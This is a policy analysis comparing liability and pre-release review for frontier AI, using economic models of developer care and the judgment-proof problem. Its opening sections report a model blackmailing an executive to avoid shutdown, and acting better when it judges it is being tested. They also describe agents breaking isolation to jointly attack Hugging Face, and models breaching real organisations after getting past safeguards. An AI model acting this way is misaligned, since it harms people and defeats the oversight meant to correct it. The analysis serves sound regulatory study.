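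A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the job of handling email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the belief may not account for the whole difference. Still, if models can tell tests from real use, a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is weak evidence that they will behave well after release.

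Testers can also miss an AI agent's mistakes by checking only its final result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods did this, checking, for example, whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will see only by going through every step. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

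### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer's own review can therefore stop an important product, even when the developer loses sales and no regulator has ordered it to wait.

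It is hard to conclude much more from one case. OpenAI made the decision two months after its models had attacked Hugging Face, when it had unusually strong reasons to be cautious. Another company, or OpenAI in a quieter year, might have released a model with the same results. Outsiders also can't tell whether the refusal was right, because nothing happens whether the withheld model was dangerous or safe. Since only wrong approvals are likely to come to light, a reviewer who fears blame will tend to refuse too often.

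### When the harm comes before the release

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 copies of the models were running as agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation would be scored.

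The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). According to AFP, it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website that held health statistics.

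All of these incidents happened during training or testing, so a review at release would have come too late to prevent them. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it a chance to use them. To find out what a model can do, testers often need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, and developers frequently give the American centre such versions. More revealing tests make it more important to keep the model inside the test environment.

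Review therefore has to start earlier, with checks on the test environment and on the model at several points during training. In its report on GPT-5, METR said that developers would ideally run such evaluations before or during training. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a system in which a developer would need the government's permission to train a model, to publish its weights and to sell access to it. Earlier checks add to the cost, and testers have to judge a model that will still change before anyone uses it. But these checks may also save money, because a developer that learns of a problem halfway through training can change course before paying for the rest.

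### What drug regulators have that AI regulators lack

Regulators have reviewed medicines in stages for decades. A company tests a new drug on animals, then on a few healthy people, then on patients, and may sell the drug only if the regulator accepts the results. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation.

The tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. The regulator demands more evidence than a drug company would want for its own decision, which leads to better trials, and it can insist on particular methods because the company needs its approval. A reputation for honest testing can also get the company's next drug approved sooner, so even a company that already makes plenty of money has a reason to behave well.

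Carpenter and Ezell then list what makes this possible for drugs and ask whether AI has it.

| What drug regulators can rely on | How frontier AI compares |
|---|---|
| A fixed product, the molecule | Developers, customers and users keep changing the model |
| A manageable number of known companies | A few large developers now, perhaps many smaller ones if training gets cheaper |
| Familiar harms that show up in large samples | Many possible harms that nobody has seen or thought of |
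| Clinical trials that outsiders know about | Internal tests that developers document unevenly and often keep private |
| Insurers, police and others who make secret sales difficult | Large training runs that data centres could notice, but also foreign or hidden projects |
| Doctors who control how patients use the drug | No comparable profession |

Carpenter and Ezell regard the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of well-defined risks as the most serious of these gaps. Drug regulators know, for example, that drugs often damage the liver. They can measure the damage, and a trial with thousands of patients shows how often it happens. AI testers have to guess what might go wrong before they can look for it. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. The tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices,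 so regulators had no warning of what such a fall would do.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurers separately estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. They borrow the idea from terrorism insurance, where the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The method can make testers look for dangers that have never occurred, but the probabilities would still be educated guesses, with no trial to check them against.

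Another difference is how quickly AI capabilities are growing. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that models' time horizon in hacking (the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a human expert) had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded this trend. Even at the estimated rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mark and Scher worry that American agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up. Drug approval took decades to develop. The federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market from 1906, but it didn't review them before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962.

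Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval system for AI. They expect that regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as requiring developers to report their test results. They also see a danger in learning gradually, because the worst accidents may be hard to recover from. Their comparison makes a full approval system look premature, but it does not weaken the case for more testing. A regulator needs a reliable pass mark before it can sensibly forbid releases, but testing is useful without one because developers can fix the weaknesses that testers report.

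### Whether a later inquiry would do better

Lemley could leave mistakes to the courts because they examine patents much more thoroughly than the patent office does. With AI, too, review after the fact sometimes catches more. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because it knew which agents to study and what they had done. Anyone looking for trouble beforehand would first have had to think of an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. Widespread use also exposes a model to far more situations than testers can invent, as the lawsuits over teenagers' long conversations with chatbots show.

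For abilities that testers already know to look for, review before release has the advantage over liability. With a few thousand dollars' worth of attempts, testers can show before release that a model can break into a certain kind of network. A court would need years and much more money to establish that the same model had helped with a particular break-in, and by then criminals could have used it many times. Drug regulators face a similar problem after approval, when companies have less reason to cooperate. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved new drugs in 2008, it had companies promise 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

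## When the threat of damages makes developers careful

Lemley's argument for light patent review assumed that somebody would sue and that the loser could pay. When an AI model causes harm, the injured person has to sue, and may not know that a model was involved. The effect of liability on a developer's care depends on how often injured people sue and win, even when the harm is small enough for the developer to pay.

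### How much care a developer will buy

Economists describe a developer's choice with a simple model. The developer spends an amount x on care, such as extra testing or better filters. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) that its AI model causes a harm of size h. Society bears the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best x is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A developer that always pays for the harm in full faces exactly this sum, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. If it has to pay in only a fraction q of cases, because some victims never sue or lose when they do, it minimises a smaller sum:

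x + q × p(x) × h

Suppose that a flaw could cause $10 million of harm, and that the developer can spend up to $300,000 on preventing it.

| Spent on care | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost if q is 40% | Developer's cost if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $600,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $200,000 | 3% | $500,000 | $320,000 | $230,000 |
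| $300,000 | 2.5% | $550,000 | $400,000 | $325,000 |

The first $100,000 spent on care reduces expected harm by $500,000, so a developer will spend it if it expects to pay for more than 20% of the harm. The next $100,000 reduces expected harm by only $200,000, so a developer will spend it only if it expects to pay for more than 50%. Society does best if the developer spends the full $200,000, but one that expects to pay for 40% of the harm spends only $100,000, and one that expects to pay for 10% spends nothing.

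These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule can work better when q is moderate. If a court would accept $200,000 of spending as reasonable care, a developer that spends that much owes no damages, so its total cost is $200,000. When q is 40%, spending less would bring its total cost to at least $300,000, so it takes full care. The same holds whenever q is above 20%.

But the court has to know what reasonable care was and see whether the developer took it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that people facing a negligence rule will neglect precautions that courts cannot observe, such as checking the mirror often while driving. At an AI company, such a precaution might be reading the transcripts of safety tests attentively.

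Negligence also leaves victims to bear whatever harm remains after reasonable care, which is an expected $300,000 in the example. If releasing the model is worth $400,000 before the cost of care, the developer will release it and keep $200,000 after paying for care, even though the release costs society $500,000 in care and expected harm. Weil illustrates the same problem with a driver whose trip no court would question.

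Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil exaggerates it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that courts can treat the release itself as careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also doubts that a jury would sympathize much with a developer that said it couldn't have predicted or prevented what its model did.

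Strict liability can make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm their models did but collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, the developer might make the model refuse far more often than would be good for its users. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the useful kinds of AI development. But a general subsidy would not make this developer more willing to let the model answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could run a scheme precise enough to reward individual capabilities.

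### What decides between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that determine whether society should rely on liability or on regulation:

- whether the private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
- whether the injurer could pay for all the harm;
- whether anyone would sue it;
- what each system costs to run.

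He thought that existing law broadly matched these considerations. If someone chops down their tree and it lands on a neighbour's garage, no regulator would have known more about the tree than its owner did. The neighbour knows whom to sue, and the owner can probably pay for the garage, so the law leaves most such accidents to liability. But if a factory exposes people to a carcinogen, a patient who develops lung cancer decades later may be unable to tell whether it came from work, medical X-rays or neither, and the factory may not have enough money to compensate all the patients. Governments regulate such dangers heavily.

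### One standard for everyone, with liability on top

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) states part of this argument mathematically. In the model, each party knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across parties. The regulator therefore has to set a single standard of care, and the best one suits the average party. Less dangerous parties then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Liability lets each party match its care to its own risk, but all of them take too little care because they may not be sued or may be unable to pay the full damages.

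In Shavell's example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. The ideal spending on care is about $69 for the least dangerous party and about $92 for the most dangerous, and the best single standard is $86.12. Liability alone works better than the standard alone if victims sue 90% of the time and each party has $80,000 to pay damages, but the standard works better if victims sue half the time and each party has $60,000.

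Shavell then considers parties that must meet a standard and are also liable for any harm. Suppose the regulator lowers the standard a little. Without liability, every party would cut its spending to the new minimum. With liability, the most dangerous parties keep spending more than the minimum because they have the most to lose in court. Only the less dangerous parties cut back, and many of them were spending too much anyway. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability. It usually still needs some standard, because the less dangerous parties may also escape paying for harm and would take too little care without one.

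| Chance of a lawsuit | Assets of each party | Best standard alongside liability | Parties that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $80,000 | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| 65% | $70,000 | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| 50% | $60,000 | $86.12 | All of them |

With a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the threat of damages doesn't lead any party to spend more than $86.12, so adding liability to the standard achieves nothing. If every victim sued and every party could pay in full, the standard would be unnecessary. Between these extremes, using both is better than using either alone.

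In the 65% case, Shavell's formula gives an average cost of care and harm of about $96.07 per party with both instruments and $96.12 with the standard alone. The gain is tiny partly because the ideal amounts of care differ little in his example. The harms that AI models could do differ by far more than a factor of ten, so a single standard would suit them worse and adding liability would help more. But this works only if liability reaches the most dangerous developers, who are also the most likely to cause harm they can't pay for.

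Unlike Shavell's regulator, reviewers of frontier models can also examine each model and set stricter requirements for the dangerous ones, because there are only a few dozen a year. Shavell's analysis applies better to the thousands of companies that fine-tune models or build products on them, because no regulator could examine every company individually.

### The cost of running each system

Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check the careful along with the careless. In Shavell's example, the average chance of an accident under liability is about 0.0003. He supposes that settling or trying a dispute costs about $200 on average, since nine out of ten disputes settle cheaply. The expected cost per party is then

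0.0003 × $200 = $0.06

A regulator would be cheaper only if it could check each party for less than six cents, although it could save money by checking a random sample. Shavell (2012) later made the same point about negligence. Courts examine a defendant's conduct only after harm has happened, so they can examine it in more detail than a regulator does. Lemley's argument about patents relied on the same saving.

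Much of this advantage disappears for frontier models. When millions of people use a model, some of them are almost certain to be injured, and OpenAI already faces more than a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT. If each side spent the $1.5 million that Lemley estimated for a patent case through trial and appeal, one case would cost $3 million. That is close to the $3.3 million per model that American government testers could spend with a budget of $100 million a year.

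### From an injury to a judgment

A developer's chance of having to pay combines several smaller chances. Suppose that 60% of victims find out that an AI model was involved, half of those sue, and half of the lawsuits succeed:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The developer with the $10 million flaw would spend nothing on care if q were 15%, under either strict liability or negligence, even though none of these numbers looks hopeless for victims.

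Conversations with a chatbot can leave good evidence, since the developer runs the model on its own servers and can keep a record of what it wrote. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, nobody disputes that Adam Raine used ChatGPT. Publishing a model's weights removes most of that evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that if a criminal downloads a model and uses it in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to show which model it was. A developer can thus reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. He thinks negligence partly offsets this, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. But a jury will hear the case only if somebody has identified the model.

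Misuse complicates liability even when the model is known. The criminal is the obvious person to sue but may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Courts seldom hold the seller of a dangerous thing strictly liable, reasoning, for example, that the danger of guns lies in their improper use and not in their sale. A victim can still argue that the developer was negligent, perhaps because it left out a safeguard that its competitors had. Negligence is harder to argue when the misused ability has many good uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair the software as well as attack it, so the developer may have been right to release the model even though one attacker benefited.

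Other harms are spread too thinly for any one person to sue over. If a model's bad advice costs ten million people $5 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $5. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people's claims, can help, and so can a state attorney general, but somebody still has to notice the loss and trace it to the model.

The threat of damages also weakens when several companies share responsibility. An AI product may involve the developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and a business that offers it to customers. Guttel, who studies liability shared among several injurers, gives two reasons why none of them may take a precaution. Each may hope that another will, and each may find that its own share of the damages is smaller than the cost. Suppose a filter costs $400,000 and would prevent $900,000 of expected harm, which three companies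 would otherwise split equally. Each would save only $300,000 by buying the filter, so none of them will unless they agree to share the cost. Guttel also finds that liability can lead companies to spend too much on precautions when one company's precautions make another's more effective.

Some victims have no negligence claim. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's carelessness causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. Under existing negligence law, the customer can't recover the money from the developer, so q is zero however strong the evidence. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

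### What it takes to prove carelessness

A family suing for negligence has to show what the developer should have done differently. This usually requires an expert witness, and the best experts tend to be developers' current or former employees. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading independent testing organisations were founded by former employees of these companies, some of whom probably still own shares in them. The organisations also rely on developers' goodwill for access to new models. He thinks academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A plaintiff who obtains a company's internal documents may therefore have nobody to explain them to the jury.

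Expert evidence also adds to the expense, which can decide whether a lawsuit happens. Take a claim worth $500,000 with an even chance of success. If it costs $300,000 to pursue, the plaintiff can expect to lose money:

0.5 × $500,000 − $300,000 = −$50,000

If the plaintiff had the same chance of winning without $150,000 of expert evidence, the expected gain from suing would be $100,000. The plaintiff would also have a stronger position in settlement talks, because the developer would know that the threat of a trial was serious.

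Delay, as in the Raine family's lawsuit, further weakens the threat of damages. Developers replace their models so often that a court may rule on one that nobody uses any more.

However, a company can lose more from a lawsuit than it pays in damages. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the harm litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the payout does. Garcia's lawsuit made news around the world long before it settled. A developer with a small chance of paying damages may therefore be more careful than the simple model predicts, at least about harms that would make headlines. Fear of publicity adds little deterrence for injuries that nobody connects to the company.

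Court errors can make developers too cautious. If juries sometimes punish careful developers, some of them will hold back useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that this unpredictability can itself justify setting safety standards in advance.

### Letting an evident malfunction speak for itself

Judges can change many of these rules without a new statute. Ramakrishnan's main proposal on proof is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". Under this doctrine, if a plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should send the case to the jury, which should be allowed to find the developer careless without expert testimony or other evidence of what the developer did wrong.

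The idea extends a rule that courts already apply to accidents that normally happen only through carelessness. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the injured person doesn't need to explain how the workers mishandled it. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan would bring this second rule into the negligence law that governs AI developers, so it would apply whether or not a court regards a model as a product. It would also cover harm from a model the developer was using internally and had never sold.

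He suggests several definitions of a malfunction. It could be behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, behaviour that violates a clear public expectation of safety, or behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions for the model. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would probably qualify under any of these definitions. So would one that agrees with a psychotic user's baseless belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, which a lawsuit over a killing alleges ChatGPT did.

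Under the milder version of the proposal, the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful, while a stronger version would require the developer to prove this. Either version would mainly make good claims cheaper and more predictable. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of such flagrant behaviour could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury under the present rules, and he cites the judge's refusal to dismiss Garcia's case as early support.

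The proposal would do less for everyone else. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, so it doesn't help someone who can't tell which model a hacker used. It also doesn't help much when the model did what a criminal user asked. The parties will also dispute what counts as a malfunction. A medical chatbot that invents a plainly false fact has malfunctioned, but one whose reasonable diagnosis turns out to be wrong may have done as well as a good doctor would, even if the patient dies. The doctrine would therefore increase q a good deal for harms in which a known model does something outrageous to a known person, and leave it almost unchanged for the rest.

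### Where liability alone does well enough

Liability works with little review when the victim can recognise the harm, trace it to one developer and afford to sue, and the developer can pay. Many business uses of AI meet these conditions. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its records and the agent deletes $2 million worth of them. The company notices within hours, knows which developer made the agent, probably has a log of every step and can sue under its contract. A large developer can easily pay $2 million and has a strong reason to prevent the next deletion, so a government tester who spent weeks looking for this flaw before release would add little.

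Injuries to chatbot users come fairly close, if somebody has kept the conversations. The main doubts there are about causation and the cost of proof, and Ramakrishnan's doctrine would reduce that cost. Fraud against strangers is much further away. A pensioner who loses $3,000 to a caller with a cloned voice can't tell which model produced it, and few lawyers would take her case even if she could. The developer could easily pay her but has almost no reason to expect that it will have to. A test before release is more likely than the prospect of her lawsuit to make the developer take precautions against that kind of fraud, if anything does.

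## Harms that damages cannot repair

Liability can make a developer careful if victims can sue and the developer can pay. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, millions of people could die before anyone traced the outbreak to the model, and no company could pay for the deaths. Lemley did not have to account for such losses, because most of the harm from a bad patent ends when a court strikes it down.

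### Four ways damages can fail

Damages may be a poor remedy for any of four reasons:

- The loss is greater than everything the developer owns.
- Nobody can undo it, for instance because people have died.
- Nobody is left to sue or to receive the money.
- Nobody can recall the model, because the developer has published its weights.

| | $2 billion cyberattack | Pandemic | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
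| Loss exceeds the developer's assets | Only if the developer is small | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can undo the loss | Mostly untrue, since the loss is mainly money | True for everyone who dies | True |
| Nobody is left to sue or be paid | No | No, but survivors may not know whom to sue | Yes |
| Nobody can recall the model | Only if its weights are public | Only if its weights are public | No longer matters |

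Liability works best for the cyberattack, which causes a $2 billion loss. At its 2026 level of revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in less than two weeks, and it could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A start-up worth $20 million that had fine-tuned somebody else's model could pay only 1% of the loss. If the weights were public, other criminals could repeat the attack even after the first victims had won in court. Developers can also lose control of models they try to restrict. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports of unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos, although the company had heavily restricted access to it.

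Damages cannot bring back the dead, but the threat of having to pay them can prevent deaths. If a court would make a developer pay $10 million for each death its model causes, and the developer has the money, it has a strong reason to prevent those deaths. The threat fails when the developer can't pay or nobody can make it pay. Irreversible harm is therefore a much more serious problem for liability when it would also bankrupt the developer.

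Damages could not repair the harm from a pandemic, which would also cross borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Even this simple claim, which he did not pursue, raised hard questions about which country's courts and laws applied. Governments sometimes cover nuclear losses that private insurers can't, but Tran expects the worst AI harms to exceed what any single state could remedy.

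Nuclear power is probably the closest precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US law limits the industry's liability for an accident to the most insurance it can get. This helps victims collect quickly, but a reactor accident can do more damage than the limit covers. The United States also requires operators to get a licence before they run a reactor, so it doesn't rely on the threat of damages alone.

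Damages could not compensate for human extinction. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, said in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that about 100 billion people have lived so far and that trillions more might follow if humanity survives. Extinction would prevent all of those future lives, and courts do not award damages to people who will never be born.

### The developer's share of a $5 trillion loss

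Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, has described a hypothetical cyberattack in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Ball concluded that such a company has little incentive to prevent the attack if prevention is costly. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes the example and replies that the incentive is large but still smaller than it should be.

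To see how much smaller, suppose that the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening and that a review before release would remove a tenth of that chance. The expected gains are:

Society: 0.0001 × 0.1 × $5 trillion = $50 million

Developer: 0.0001 × 0.1 × $800 billion = $8 million

If the review costs $20 million, it is worth doing, but a developer that considers only its own money will not pay for it. The review would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than $2 trillion. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Even a company worth $1 trillion would gain only $10 million from the review.

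The developer's gain from the review seems better estimated at $8 million than at the $4 million that follows from Baker's way of counting its loss. Because much of a company's value is goodwill, Baker assumes that an $800 billion company would collapse once it had to pay $400 billion, and he counts only the $400 billion as its loss. But its shareholders would lose the full $800 billion, however little of it reached the victims.

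The developer would still spend something on safety if each extra dollar reduced the risk by less than the one before, a case Baker also considers. With his $400 billion limit, the company spends $13.3 million, while the ideal amount for society is $35.2 million. If the owners stand to lose the full $800 billion, the same calculation gives about $19 million. That is more than half the ideal amount, but it would leave society with an expected loss of about $54 million, six times what would remain after ideal spending.

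### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, exactly as they would if the harm were $30,000. In the formula for choosing a level of care x, the party's assets y therefore limit the harm h that it takes into account, and it minimises

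x + p(x) × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Once h is larger than y, making the accident worse doesn't change the sum, so the party has no reason to take more care.

A developer that can pay $800 billion of a $5 trillion loss behaves as if it would pay for 16% of the harm. If victims also had only a 15% chance of winning, it would behave as if it would pay for

0.16 × 0.15 = 2.4%

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who avoid being caught, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. They call for different remedies. Courts could make up for victims who never sue by awarding more to those who do, but doubling a $5 trillion award would not get more money from a company that already can't pay it.

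Shavell found that two of a company's decisions can be distorted when its assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if society would be better off without it. If it builds the plant, it may also spend too little on safety. An AI developer faces similar decisions about whether to release a model and how carefully to test it.

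The company also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

### Whether negligence does better

In Shavell's model, a party that can't pay for the whole harm may still take full care under a negligence rule, because doing so lets it escape liability. But a party with too few assets will take too little care under either negligence or strict liability.

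Ramakrishnan uses this result to defend negligence for AI. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of a $5 trillion loss. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and could survive.

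He also gives figures for a developer with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three levels of safety:

| Safety level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
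| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses basic safety. Under negligence, its choice depends on which level courts require. If they required advanced safety and always recognised it, the developer would buy it, since spending $50 million and avoiding liability is better than an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts required comprehensive safety, which is best for society, the developer would do better to stay with basic safety and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger levels therefore holds only for advanced safety.

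A negligence rule may not persuade the developer to carry out the $20 million review either. Courts usually hold a careless company liable only if the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. This review would prevent one catastrophe in ten, so after most catastrophes the developer could truthfully say that the review would have made no difference. Even if courts could identify exactly the cases in which the review would have helped, skipping it would add only $8 million to what the developer expects to pay.

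Shavell's general result is also in some doubt, because he assumed that care takes effort rather than money. According to a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability leads to more care than negligence if the care costs money, as most testing does. Shavell considered the effect of spending on a party's assets unimportant, and $20 million is very little compared with $800 billion.

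### Adding the losses that nobody pays for

Lemley's break-even rule compared the cost of more review with the cost of the disputes it would prevent. For AI models, the rule also has to include the harm itself. More review pays for itself when

extra review cost per model < chance of a failure × fraction of failures that the review prevents × (cost of lawsuits + loss the developer pays for + loss nobody pays for)

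In Ball's example, the developer can pay for $800 billion and the remaining $4.2 trillion falls on others. Leaving out the cost of lawsuits, the two losses make the review worth

$8 million + $42 million = $50 million

A developer should be willing to buy this review if it costs less than $8 million. If it costs between $8 million and $50 million, society gains from it, but someone has to require it or help pay for it. Above $50 million, it isn't worth doing.

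A $20 million review breaks even if it removes 4% of the risk. A $3.3 million test, the amount American government testers might one day have for each model, would break even at less than 1% if it caused no delay. The developer would pay for that test only if it removed more than about 4%. Uncompensated losses therefore make a test worthwhile even if it removes only a small share of the risk, but this result still depends on the original 1-in-10,000 estimate.

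### When a developer has little left to lose

A developer worth $800 billion has a reason to be careful because it could lose that value. Ramakrishnan points out that this reason disappears once the company has caused a catastrophe it cannot pay for. The lawsuits may take years, and in the meantime the company may take on risky work in the hope of earning enough to survive, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

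Suppose the $800 billion developer owes $1 trillion for an earlier disaster. It can do steady work that will certainly add $50 billion to its value, or it can rush out a powerful new model. The new model has a 30% chance of adding $400 billion, a 60% chance of adding nothing and a 10% chance of causing another $5 trillion loss.

| | Steady work | Rushed model |
|---|---|---|
| What the owners can expect to have if the company owes nothing | $850 billion | $840 billion |
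| What the owners can expect to have if it owes $1 trillion | $0 | $60 billion |
| Expected gain or loss to society | $50 billion gain | $380 billion loss |

A financially healthy company would choose the steady work, but the indebted one prefers the rushed model because steady work leaves its owners with nothing and a second disaster can't make them any poorer.

Creditors or a bankruptcy court might take control before the company could gamble. Ramakrishnan also expects the problem to be milder under a negligence rule, because the company may escape paying for the first disaster, and reckless behaviour before the trial could turn the jury against it. But he thinks a government rescue would not remove the temptation, because the executives who make the decisions could still lose their own fortunes and positions.

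A developer could come close to bankruptcy without causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's forecasts suggested that it would spend more cash than it took in until 2030, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), although the leading developers' revenue has grown very quickly since then. Higher damages would bring bankruptcy closer, which would make a developer more likely to gamble on a risky release. A regulator with the power to forbid releases can stop a developer whatever its finances.

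### Learning before an irreversible release

Some economists ask how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning how dangerous it is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) in which adoption is gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Waiting can be worthwhile if society may learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

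For AI models, this depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights. Suppose that smaller attacks give warning in half of the cases where a model would cause the $5 trillion attack. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw it in time, which reduces the expected loss from $500 million to $250 million. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model, so the expected loss stays at $500 million. A review that removes a tenth of the remaining risk is therefore worth $50 million before the weights are published and $25 million before a release that the developer can reverse.

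Joshua Gans (2025) reached a different result, which Gan also reports: when society learns about a technology by using it, the value of learning is generally a reason to adopt it faster. Waiting does not reveal dangers that appear only in use. The two results are compatible, because a developer can learn from limited use while it can still withdraw the model. Someone who accepts both should favour early use of a model that its developer can switch off, and be much more cautious about publishing its weights.

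### From uncompensable harm to heavier review

The case for reviewing frontier models more heavily than developers would choose to depends on four claims:

1. A frontier model could cause harm that damages cannot make good, and the chance is large enough to matter.
2. Developers will not take enough care for other reasons.
3. Review would find some of the danger, and somebody would act on the findings.
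4. The harm prevented would be worth more than the cost of the review, including any delay.

People dispute all four.

### Disputed probabilities

We can't estimate the chance of a $5 trillion loss from past cases, because AI has never caused one. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record has caused. The $5 trillion attack Ball describes would do fifty times as much damage as the $100 billion one.

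A sceptic can reasonably treat this record as evidence that such attacks are very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues warn against relying on it too much, because people tend to infer future risks only from past experience.

Ball considers it highly unlikely that an AI system could take over the world, because it would need money and secret knowledge, have to deal with systems too complex to predict, and keep running into human oversight. The blogger alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, answers that solving problems as they appear works only if people can recover from each failure, and that a capable enough system might stop them from correcting it. This is a reason to consider such a failure very serious, but not evidence of how likely it is.

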